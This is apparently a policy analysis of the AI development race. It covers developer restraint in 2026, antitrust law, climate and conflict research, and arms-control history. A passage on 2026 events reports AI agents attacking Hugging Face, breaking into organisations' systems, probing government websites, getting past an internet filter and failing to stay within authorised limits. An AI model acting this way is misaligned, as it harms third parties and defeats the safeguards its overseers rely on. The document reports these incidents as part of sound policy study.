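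Gan also assumes that adding a developer doesn't change the industry's total hazard if all developers choose the same research share. If each new developer instead adds its own hazard, developers may put less into research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises with each developer added, from one up to five.

The two papers differ on how much one company's restraint would achieve. According to UChicago Harris, competitors would probably slow down if a company convincingly committed to moving more cautiously. In Gan's example, one of three developers cuts its research to the level that would be best for the industry, but the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If a rule held all three to the first developer's level, the chance would fall to 6%.

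### Finances and restraint in 2026

Developers have had plenty of money in 2026. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times reported that month that OpenAI's had passed $40 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. On 19 November, Anthropic listed its shares after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

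AI developers' record on restraint is mixed. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In a signed statement in July, senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

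Also in July, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. It stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

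In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common safety standards and international coordination on the pace of progress. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to admit such evaluators too. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. Altman suggested that OpenAI might delay its own share offering to focus on safety.

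Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the decision to agents that had probed government websites, while OpenAI cited an agent that had got past an internet filter during training in its report. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

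Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, promising internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI and no penalty for breaking it.

In October and November, Anthropic went further alone. Amodei announced on 30 November that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions). Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make future models more capable. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale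 research continued during the delay.

In most of these measures, one company restrains itself without cooperating with others. The promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators come closest to cooperation.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This fits the prediction that more resources bring AGI sooner, but METR's researchers thought that help from AI itself explained much of the speedup.

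### Whether money or incidents explain the restraint

Rich companies may have paused because they could afford to, but money alone cannot be enough, because Anthropic weakened its pledge in February even though its revenue was growing quickly. Google can draw on Alphabet's profits, yet it launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source.

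The timing of Anthropic's delay also fits this explanation poorly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October, before it received the $81 billion. Anthropic may still have counted on the money when it decided to delay.

The delay may simply have done Anthropic little harm. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's main example, however, arriving six weeks after two evenly matched rivals lowers a developer's chance of winning only from 33% to 31%. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

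Anthropic gave up more by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. Outsiders cannot check that estimate. Tech Trenches objects that they also cannot check when Anthropic originally planned to begin training its next model, although a false statement in the prospectus would have carried legal risk.

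The other explanation is that security incidents forced the companies to stop. It fits the pauses in August and September well, because they came within weeks of an incident and covered the kind of work that had gone wrong. It fits Anthropic's November delay less well, since Amodei said no actual or suspected incident had prompted it. The summer's incidents may still have persuaded the company to raise its standards.

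The pauses do not contradict Tan's argument that a warning shot would leave the race unchanged unless it led to new rules, because that argument applies to a catastrophe that would hurt all rivals equally. A company whose agents break into other people's systems faces costs that its rivals do not, such as lawsuits and lost customers. The US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating how AI companies contain and disclose such incidents, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. As one would expect, the clearest pauses came from the companies whose systems had caused the trouble.

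Incidents seem to explain the timing and scope of the summer pauses better than money does, though money may have made the pauses easier to sustain. Funding was plentiful throughout 2026, so the year doesn't show how developers behave when it is scarce. A period in which investors withdrew and incidents continued would be a better test. Until then, an assessor can reasonably expect an incident to slow the responsible company for a few weeks, but cannot assume that its rivals will slow too.

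### Why developers ask for regulation

On 30 November, Amodei also asked Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

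Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such requests may be only partly public-spirited. A company that wants to spend more on safety may want a rule that makes its rivals do the same. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than start-ups.

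Both may be right. If compliance costs drove out small developers, the survivors would profit, and the model of a fixed pool suggests that the race could also become safer. The details of a rule matter more than its sponsors' motives. A limit on the speed of the largest developers restrains the companies asking for it, whereas a long list of required audits mainly burdens companies that don't already undergo them.

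### What antitrust law permits

American law lets a company slow down by itself but makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. They argue that the public replies to Amodei's essay amounted to an agreement that would give subscribers less for their money, and they cite the July statement as an earlier sign of coordination.

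Public praise for a rival's essay seems to be weak evidence of a binding deal, but *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that competition lawyers in the United States feared a collective slowdown could be illegal. A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding among engineers protected public safety.

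Companies have more freedom to set technical standards together. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint ventures and standards work, so a court weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. The accord's promise of regular meetings to set safety standards could still raise antitrust concerns.

| What the companies do | Likely position under US antitrust law |
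|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | Lawful |
| Rivals jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Generally protected as petitioning the government |
| Rivals develop common safety tests | Courts weigh benefits against harm to competition |
| Rivals agree among themselves to slow down | Open to challenge |
| Congress sets a limit for all of them | Lawful, since companies are obeying a statute |

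Under antitrust law, companies can therefore share safety work more easily than they can declare limits on development. Amodei acknowledged the problem in September and said it would help if the government mediated talks between developers "or at least" enabled them. A more sympathetic administration could promise not to prosecute, but that would not stop private lawsuits, and a later administration could withdraw the promise. An exemption passed by Congress would protect companies more firmly.

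## Judging environmental conditions: climate, disasters and energy

Almost no study measures how environmental stress affects AI rivals. Those who expect it to harm cooperation usually argue that drought, heat and disasters lead to conflict, and that conflict makes rivals race harder. Researchers have tested the first claim many times, mostly for conflicts within states, but have hardly tested the second. Others argue that a shared danger brings rivals together. Environmental conditions can also affect the race more directly, by limiting the supply of electricity, water and chips.

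### From climate stress to conflict

*The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict* (Koubi, 2025) describes two ways climate change can lead to conflict. Directly, heat makes people more aggressive, and scarcity makes groups compete for water and farmland. Indirectly, climate change worsens economic hardship and drives migration, and both can cause unrest.

*Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) combined the results of 60 studies. It included only studies that compared a place with itself at different times, because countries such as Norway and Nigeria differ in far more than climate. In the typical study, violence between individuals rose by 4% and conflict between groups by 14% when the climate became warmer or rainfall more extreme by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a place's climate normally varies).

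Later estimates are lower. *Climate and Conflict*, a 2015 review of 55 studies, estimated that conflict between groups rises 11% for each standard deviation increase in temperature, according to Hardy's *The Environment as Casualty of War* (2025). *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (2024), by Burke, Ferguson, Hsiang and Miguel, expanded the analysis to 80 studies. The IGC, a research centre on economic growth, reports the paper's result as an increase of about 2.5% for a "moderate worsening" of the climate, which seems to mean roughly one standard deviation.

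The difference is large over several decades. Hsiang and colleagues expected inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. At three standard deviations, an effect of 14% per standard deviation compounds to 48% more conflict between groups, while 2.5% compounds to 8%. The newer figure, 2.5%, is the better starting point. Both calculations assume that people will respond to lasting warming as they have to unusual weather, but people may adapt.

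John Halstead (2023) doubts much of this research. In a climate report written to accompany the book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that the 2015 review counted riots, coups and institutional change as conflict between groups. The review even included a study that found droughts led to more democracy.

Halstead also examines a 2009 study by Burke and colleagues, which projected that warming would increase civil war in Africa by about 50% by 2030, even with strong economic growth. Instead, the number of large civil wars there fell by about half between 2002 and 2008, which Burke and colleagues credited to faster growth and more democracy. Their result also seems to depend on counting only wars that killed at least 1,000 people a year, since it nearly disappears with a cutoff of 500 or 2,000.

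More recent trends look worse. JRC (2026), a brief from the European Commission's research centre, reports 61 civil and interstate conflicts in 2024, the most on record. But wars become more or less common for many reasons, so neither the earlier fall nor the recent rise is good evidence about how climate affects conflict.

For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Mach, Kraan and colleagues interviewed 11 leading researchers who had often disagreed, including Burke and Fearon, whose bargaining model appeared earlier. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced 3% to 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the previous century. They ranked climate well below poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence.

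| Climate | Average estimate of a substantial increase in conflict risk | Range across experts |
|---|---|---|
| Experience to date | 5% of conflicts | 0–15% |
| About 4°C of warming | 26% probability | 10–50% |

For about 2°C of warming, the average was 13%. Both estimates for the future assume that societies stay as rich or poor as they are now, so they would be too high if poor countries developed quickly. Hulme objects in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage* that the study does not make clear whether it attributes conflict to climate or to climate change. A drought that would have happened without warming is part of the climate but not an effect of climate change. This distinction matters less for judging an AI race, because a drought puts the same pressure on a government whatever caused it.

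*Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* (Berwyn, 2026) reports on a study that linked armed conflict between 1950 and 2023 to El Niño and a similar cycle in the Indian Ocean. The risk rose mainly when drought passed a critical level in vulnerable regions, including parts of Africa and Southeast Asia.

None of those regions has a leading AI developer, so a conflict there would affect the race only if it affected relations between the countries that do. Halstead cites research finding that a civil war makes a military dispute between two countries 50% to 80% more likely. If the chance of a dispute were otherwise 1% a year, a civil war would raise it to between 1.5% and 1.8%.

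Halstead thinks climate change has little influence on the risk of war between the United States and China. He thinks the main causes are China's growing power and the dispute over Taiwan, and expects even 4°C of warming to have only small effects on either country's economy. He finds it more plausible that climate change could contribute to a war between India and Pakistan, where about 40% of workers are in agriculture. But neither country is likely to be the first to build advanced AI.

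### From conflict to the AI race

McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that climate change could make the AI race more dangerous. It could increase tension over resources such as water, and worse relations would make agreements harder to reach and technological competition stronger. Climate change could also leave people "desperate to try anything that might solve the problem", so few would support slowing down a technology that might help.

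Both arguments are plausible, but McAleese doesn't test either. The second doesn't depend on a war or even a dispute. In the earlier models, it corresponds to a larger prize for winning, much as a slump does if leaders believe AI will restore growth.

McAleese doesn't think the risk of climate catastrophe justifies hurrying to build superintelligence. He guesses that delaying it by a year would lower the existential risk from AI by about one percentage point, because researchers would have more time to make it safe. Over the same year, dangers such as climate change, nuclear war and asteroids would add only about 0.003 points. The one-point estimate is very uncertain, but his conclusion would hold unless it were more than 300 times too high. A government facing failed harvests might reason differently, since it would be worried about hunger rather than extinction.

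Halstead estimated the risk of climate change leading to an existential catastrophe through great-power war, whether AI or another technology caused the catastrophe. His best guess was about 1 in 100,000, and his pessimistic estimate was 1 in 1,000. The pessimistic estimate assumes that climate change accounts for a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan, that civil conflict accounts for a fifth of the risk of war between them, and that their rivalry accounts for a tenth of the AI risk from great-power war. Multiplying these shares shows that, even on pessimistic assumptions, climate change acting through India and Pakistan would account for only about 0.7% of the AI risk from great-power war.

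These estimates are Halstead's judgments about the chance of war, but two governments can stop cooperating long before they fight. In 2022, for example, China suspended climate talks with the United States over a dispute about Taiwan. A low chance of war is therefore weak evidence that environmental stress would leave AI talks unharmed.

An invented example shows how quickly a long chain of causes weakens. Suppose a severe drought has:

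- a 20% chance of starting a civil war that would not otherwise have happened;
- a 20% chance, if that war starts, of drawing in two AI rivals on opposite sides;
- a 25% chance, if they are drawn in, of making them abandon talks on AI.

The drought then has a 1% chance of ending the talks in this way. If the talks had a 40% chance of producing an agreement, the drought lowers that chance by only 0.4 percentage points. Doubling all three probabilities raises the chance of ending the talks to 8%, so modest errors in each estimate can produce a large error in the result.

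A drought might also harm the talks in other ways, such as by causing a dispute over food exports. Five independent chains of 1% each would add up to about 5%, so someone who lists only one may underestimate the effect. Telling a detailed story without multiplying the probabilities of its steps will probably lead to an overestimate. The calculation should also include any chains that make cooperation more likely.

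### When a shared danger brings rivals together

In 2008, Milinski and colleagues published an experiment on whether people will pay to prevent a shared loss. They gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, each player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing all of it.

A player who paid a fair share of €20 would keep the other €20 if the group succeeded. The table compares this with what each player could expect if nobody paid anything.

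| Chance of loss if the group fails | Expected earnings if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Groups clearly did better when the danger was greater, but half still failed even when success would have earned them five times as much as paying nothing. With a 90% chance of loss, the game resembles a trust dilemma, in which paying is worthwhile only if enough others pay too.

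In general, joint restraint benefits players if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than the share of their wealth they give up. Players in this experiment had to give up half, so the chance of disaster had to exceed 50%. If two states gave up a tenth of their hoped-for gains by slowing AI development, and this removed the danger completely, both would benefit whenever the chance of disaster was above 10%, though they would still have to believe it was that high to agree to slow down.

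The students also knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe. *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that cooperation usually succeeded when players knew where the dangerous threshold lay, but collapsed when they knew only a range. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be reduced cooperation much less. This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how capable a system can become before it is too dangerous to build. An agreed limit on computing power would give negotiators a definite target, but they could not be sure that staying below it was safe.

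Real disasters sometimes improve relations between rivals. In August 1999, an earthquake in Turkey killed more than 17,000 people, and Greece quickly sent rescuers. When an earthquake struck Athens three weeks later, Turkey did the same. Relations improved, and in December Greece dropped its opposition to Turkey becoming a candidate for European Union membership. But the two countries' foreign ministers had started working to improve relations before the first earthquake.

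Ilan Kelman, who has studied many cases of "disaster diplomacy", concludes that disasters can speed up diplomacy that has already begun but do not create it. The tsunami of December 2004 hit Sri Lanka and the Indonesian province of Aceh during civil wars. In Aceh, the government and the rebels signed a peace agreement within eight months, but in Sri Lanka full-scale war had returned by 2006. Tobias Ide studied 36 disasters in countries with armed conflicts for *Catastrophes, Confrontations, and Constraints* (2023). About half had no clear effect on the fighting, while some of the others made it worse and some calmed it.

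The evidence on shared water is more encouraging. Halstead cites a count of more than 3,600 water treaties between the years 805 and 1984, and a study that found no formal wars over water between 1948 and 2000. Of the 37 serious clashes in that study, 30 were between Israel and its neighbours. He also cites research that found two states were more likely to move towards peaceful relations if they had cooperated more over water in the previous ten years, especially if they were not already in acute conflict.

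Friendly states also find it easier to sign water treaties, so some of this cooperation probably results from good relations rather than causing them. It does not always last, either. The commission that manages the Indus for India and Pakistan kept working through two wars, but India suspended the underlying treaty in April 2025 after an attack in Kashmir.

The effect of a disaster on an AI race probably depends on whether the rivals were already discussing AI incidents. If they were, an earthquake or a flood could give their leaders a reason to meet and a chance to show goodwill. Rivals who aren't talking may send aid and then go on racing.

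### Whether AI resembles other shared dangers

A disaster with no connection to AI can at best improve relations between rivals. Danger from AI itself could change what they gain by racing, much as shrinking fish stocks eventually change what fleets gain by overfishing. The blogger act65 (2025) argues in *Why AGI is not like climate change* that it won't, for three reasons. Overfishing destroys the fish, so the reward for cheating shrinks, but using AI doesn't use it up. Countries make decisions about fishing and emissions repeatedly, whereas the first to build AGI might win permanently. And everyone can see when the fish run out, but a rival's lead or a flaw in its safety work is mostly invisible.

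The earlier prisoner's dilemma illustrates the first reason. Racing alone had a payoff of 5, and mutual restraint had a payoff of 3. If the payoff from racing alone falls by 10% a year, it drops below 3 after five years, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. If an early lead in AI makes later progress easier, the payoff from racing alone rises instead, and waiting makes cooperation harder.

The other two reasons are weaker. AI companies have so far released one system after another, which has given them many chances to respond to each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Some damage has also become visible. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did more to slow OpenAI than any forecast had, though it did not slow its rivals in the same way.

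act65 may also be too optimistic about climate change. Its damage has been visible for years, and countries have met regularly to discuss it, yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2024. Visible harm doesn't guarantee cooperation when each country bears only a small part of the harm it causes. If a catastrophe caused by AI would destroy the country that built it along with everyone else, that country has a stronger reason to be careful than a polluter does.

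act65 accepts that the race would start to look like a trust dilemma if a country that raced was likely to lose control of its own system. Rivals would have to learn this from evidence and persuasion, because they cannot wait for the damage to accumulate. An environmental disaster is a poor substitute for such evidence. It may make people generally more cautious, but it tells them nothing about whether they could control a superintelligence.

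### Electricity, water and chips

Environmental conditions affect AI development most directly through the resources it consumes, such as electricity. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. The United States accounted for 45% of data centres' use and China for 25%. The agency expected data centres' use to more than double by 2030, and warned that grid problems could delay about a fifth of planned data centres. A developer can build a data centre in two or three years, but a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies.

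Heat and drought also strain the electricity supply. During a heatwave, data centres need more cooling just when households are using the most electricity, and during a drought, low rivers reduce the output of hydroelectric dams. Where water is scarce, operators can choose cooling systems that need less of it, but these often use more electricity. When they do, the water shortage raises the developer's electricity bill, which increases the burden term in Richardson's equations.

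If rivals draw on the same scarce supply, whatever one company gives up may go to another, so scarcity may not make restraint easier even if it slows everyone. In the earlier trust dilemma (4 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone), a company must be more than 2/3 confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

Suppose a power shortage makes racing more expensive, so that the payoffs from racing alone and from a mutual race both fall by 0.5. The confidence needed drops to 1/2. Now suppose also that when only one company holds back, its rival gets the unused electricity. If this raises the payoff from racing alone by 0.5 and lowers the payoff from restraint alone by 0.5, the confidence needed returns to 2/3, and cooperation is no easier than it was before the shortage.

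Companies already compete for electricity. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner would restart to supply the power. A company that gives up a contract like this to slow its AI development may not get it back.

A local shortage is even less likely to produce restraint. If one regional grid stopped connecting new data centres for six months, a large developer could build in another region, rent computing power or install its own gas turbines. Smaller rivals with fewer options would fall behind. That could leave fewer companies in the race, which is safer in several of the earlier models, but it would not mean that the remaining companies were cooperating.

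The United States and China don't share a grid, so neither can use electricity that the other gives up. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, while American companies have better access to advanced chips. A prolonged electricity shortage in the United States would therefore tend to narrow the American lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a narrower lead could make China more willing to pause and the United States less willing.

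American developers cannot easily replace Taiwan as a supplier, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there. During a severe drought in 2021, the government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland to save water for homes and factories, and TSMC trucked in water. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, the company had most of its equipment working again within a day. Natural shocks on this scale have had little effect on chip supply.

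A disaster that closed TSMC's factories for months would slow American developers more than Chinese ones, because American export controls already restrict China's access to the company's best technology. It would also make existing chips more valuable, so both governments might hoard them and subsidise new factories at home. The race could slow for a year or two and then resume between rivals who depended less on each other.

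Physical limits make some kinds of restraint easier to promise. A company that can't get electricity for its next data centre until 2028 gives up almost nothing by promising not to open it before then. Rivals could use such a delay to agree on inspections and test them while little is at stake. If they wait until the new power lines are ready, each will have an expensive data centre waiting to be switched on, and more to lose from holding back.

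## Judging political instability inside a state

Many people expect political instability to ruin cooperation because a promise may not outlast the leader who made it, which lowers the effective discount factor on both sides. Countries with uncertain domestic politics also sign fewer preferential trade agreements, perhaps because their negotiators can't tell what their legislatures will accept.

The legal form of an agreement somewhat affects how long it lasts. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko compared American treaties, which need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, with executive agreements, which don't. The treaties lasted longer. Nyarko thinks this is because a president has to make political sacrifices to win the vote, so a treaty signals stronger commitment.

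But instability can also help to produce an agreement. The election of a new Iranian president, Hassan Rouhani, in 2013 helped to bring about a deal with six world powers two years later, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Barack Obama never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty. His successor, Donald Trump, withdrew from it in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

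### How doubt about a rival can lead to a deal

Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that political volatility makes arms control more likely on average. She starts by observing that a government has little use for a treaty when it feels sure how its rival will behave. If it is sure the rival would cheat, it won't sign. If it is sure the rival will show restraint, an informal understanding is enough, and neither side has to pay for monitoring or let foreigners inspect its bases.

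A new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or a wave of protests gives outsiders a reason to doubt their earlier judgment. Vaynman defines uncertainty as greatest when a government sees a 50% chance that its rival has strong incentives to cheat. A government whose estimate falls from 90% to 55% has become less certain, though it still thinks its rival is more likely than not to have those incentives. This can happen even if the government doesn't know whether the new leader is better than the old one.

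Vaynman describes two ways that doubt can lead states to an agreement. States that used to trust each other hedge by replacing their informal understanding with a written agreement and light monitoring, such as regular reports on their own forces. If they used to distrust each other, they take a risk by signing a deal they would previously have refused, but only with heavy monitoring, such as inspections on each other's territory.

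An invented example shows how the risking path works. Suppose a deal is worth 4 to a government if its rival honours it and costs the government 6 if the rival cheats undetected. Monitoring costs 0.5 and cuts the loss from cheating to 2. If p is the chance that the rival cheats, the expected payoffs are:

Without monitoring: 4(1 − p) − 6p

With monitoring: 4(1 − p) − 2p − 0.5

Having no deal is worth 0.

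| Chance that the rival cheats | Deal without monitoring | Deal with monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −5 | −1.9 | No deal |
| 50% | −1 | 0.5 | Monitored deal |
| 10% | 3 | 2.9 | Unmonitored deal |

The monitored deal is the best choice when the chance of cheating is between 12.5% and about 58%. A modest change in a government's estimate of that chance may therefore not change its decision. If a reshuffle in the rival state lowers the estimate from 90% to 80%, the government will still refuse the monitored deal because it is worth −1.3.

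Hedging requires a cheaper kind of monitoring. Suppose the two states could exchange annual reports that cost 0.1 and cut the loss from cheating to 4.5. If the chance of cheating is 5%, an informal understanding is worth 3.50 and the reports 3.48, so the states won't exchange them. If unrest in one state raises the chance to 12%, the reports are worth 2.88, compared with 2.80 for an informal understanding and 2.78 for full monitoring. The gains are small because the states would have cooperated anyway.

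The same arithmetic can include the usual worry that a successor will withdraw from the deal. Open withdrawal does a different kind of damage from secret cheating, since the other side knows at once and can respond. Suppose a successor has a chance w of withdrawing before either side has gained or lost anything. At a 50% chance of cheating, the monitored deal is then worth (1 − w) × 1 − 0.5, which is positive as long as w is below 50%. So volatility can make a deal worthwhile by reducing distrust, even if it also makes the deal quite likely to collapse.

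### What the record of agreements shows

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her broad definition includes the Cold War nuclear treaties, demilitarised zones, and terms that victors imposed on defeated states, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

In the dissertation that preceded the book, Vaynman (2014) tested the theory on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Both leadership changes and public unrest made an agreement more likely after she controlled for other influences. The effect on monitoring depended on the two states' earlier relations, as the theory predicts. In the book, she measures volatility by changes of leader and cabinet and by demonstrations, riots and strikes. Her controls include the balance of power and the cost of monitoring.

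This is the best evidence that volatility can help, but the chance of an agreement in any given year is already low. In a hypothetical example, if two rivals had a 1% chance of signing one each year and volatility doubled it, their chance over three years would rise only from about 3% to about 6%. The statistics also can't fully separate the effect of uncertainty about a new government from that of a real change in what the government wants, because the two usually occur together.

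Besides Iran, the book examines two cases outside the Cold War. Egypt and Israel fought a major war in 1973. Egypt had food riots in January 1977, and that May Israeli voters brought the Likud party to power for the first time. The two countries still signed a peace treaty in 1979 that limited their forces near the border and provided for outside observers, which fits the risking path. Vaynman treats the Lahore Declaration of February 1999, in which India and Pakistan agreed to measures such as giving notice of missile tests, as a hedge during a period of better relations. An agreement with light monitoring gives little protection if relations do not improve as hoped, and within months the two were fighting in the Kargil district of Kashmir.

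### The treaty of 1987

Vaynman's most detailed case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Talks began in 1981 and collapsed in 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and replaced many of the people who ran Soviet foreign policy, so American officials were unsure whether their old view of the Soviet government was still accurate.

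Near the end of the arms negotiations, Ronald Reagan's advisers still disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Because of this, they argued over how much verification to demand when they met him in a Miami hotel on 10 September 1987. Soviet officials were assessing Reagan too. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers wrote memos on Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and Republican losses in the midterm elections, and noted that he was in a "serious position" at home. Vaynman infers that they wondered whether such pressure had made Reagan more serious about arms limits, though she acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce.

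Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty that December. It let inspectors visit missile bases and keep a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country. Vaynman thinks the doubts on both sides probably made the treaty possible.

Other historians put more weight on a change in Soviet aims. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, explain the INF Treaty by the "new thinking" about security that began to develop in Moscow before Gorbachev announced it. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and they call the treaty a "hugely unequal agreement" that Soviet leaders nevertheless saw as being in their national interest. Reagan's long-standing wish to abolish nuclear weapons also made a deal easier.

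The two explanations are partly compatible, since new thinking can explain why Moscow offered so much and American doubt why Washington wanted inspectors at the factory gate. But the Soviet Union had also changed leaders in 1982 and 1984, and neither change led to a treaty. Those leaders, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, were elderly insiders who gave Washington little reason to expect a new policy. An assessor should therefore give much more weight to a change of leader that brings new people and new policies than to one that only fills a vacancy.

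The INF Treaty also outlasted the leaders who signed it and the Soviet Union. But its inspections ended in 2001, and Gassert, Geiger and Wentker date the first public American complaints of a Russian violation to 2014. According to New Paradigms Forum's *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts*, an account by a former member of Trump's National Security Council staff, Russia had begun deploying a missile the treaty banned by the time Trump first took office, while the United States had no equivalent because it had complied. The United States withdrew in 2019. If states agree to a deal only because they can monitor it, the monitoring has to last as long as the deal.

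### New leaders and new threats

Uncertainty can also lead rivals to threaten each other. Atkinson, Jackson and Williford (2021), in *Rivalry, Uncertainty, and Militarized Compellent Threats*, studied when states threaten force unless a rival changes its behaviour. They argue that states use such threats to find out whether a rival is still willing to bear the burden of a dispute, or to prove that they are willing themselves. Their data cover rivalries from 1918 to 2001 and include 134 threats in 9,290 observations, each covering one state's behaviour towards one rival in one year.

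A state that had changed its leader in the previous year had a 1.98% chance of making a threat, compared with 1.30% otherwise. That is an increase of about half, but only about seven extra threats per thousand observations. Atkinson and colleagues estimate that the odds of threatening a state with nuclear weapons were about 80% lower, so the increase would be even smaller between the United States and China.

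A change of leader in the target had no clear effect. Vaynman's theory is about how states respond to volatility in a rival, and this result suggests that they don't usually respond with threats. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% lower odds to nearly 70% higher odds, so the effect could still be as large as that of a state's own new leader.

The two findings can both be true. A new leader may threaten a rival to look tough while the rival is still working out what the leader wants, and the threat may then settle the rival's view. If the rival's estimate of the chance of cheating had fallen from 90% to 50% and the threat raised it to 80%, the monitored deal in the example would no longer be worthwhile. The best time for an offer may be before the new leader has taken a public position on the rivalry.

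Research suggests that domestic politics is an important factor in how rivalries and wars end. *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (1998) examined 63 long rivalries and found that domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issue were the most likely causes of their ending. Its results for political shocks depended on how it measured them, so the evidence that shocks generally end rivalries is weaker. *Ending the Korean War* argues that wars can drag on until a shift in a governing coalition changes what one side expects. Stalin died in March 1953, and the two sides signed an armistice that July after two years of talks.

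The kind of government may matter too. A study by Flores, summarised by Poliscidata, distinguishes leaders who depend on a large coalition, as in most democracies, from those who depend on a small group. It found that a change of leader never made a war more likely to end in states with large coalitions, and never made it less likely to end in states ruled through a small group. If arms control works the same way, which nobody has shown, a new leader in Beijing would be a better opportunity than a new leader in Washington.

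The prospect of a new leader can affect how a rival state behaves before the leadership changes. Poliscidata's *When Leadership Uncertainty Encourages Peace* describes a 2020 study by Robert Schub, who found that states are more willing to tolerate a costly peace if their rival may soon have a different leader. The same patience could delay an agreement on AI, because a government that expects better terms from the next president has a reason to hold out, as in Fearon's model of bargaining.

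### Who can get a treaty ratified

An American president who signs a treaty still needs 67 votes in the Senate. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) argues that a dove can win those votes, but has to concede more to senators than a hawk would. This challenges the common view that only a hawk like Richard Nixon could have made peace with China, because nobody could accuse him of being soft.

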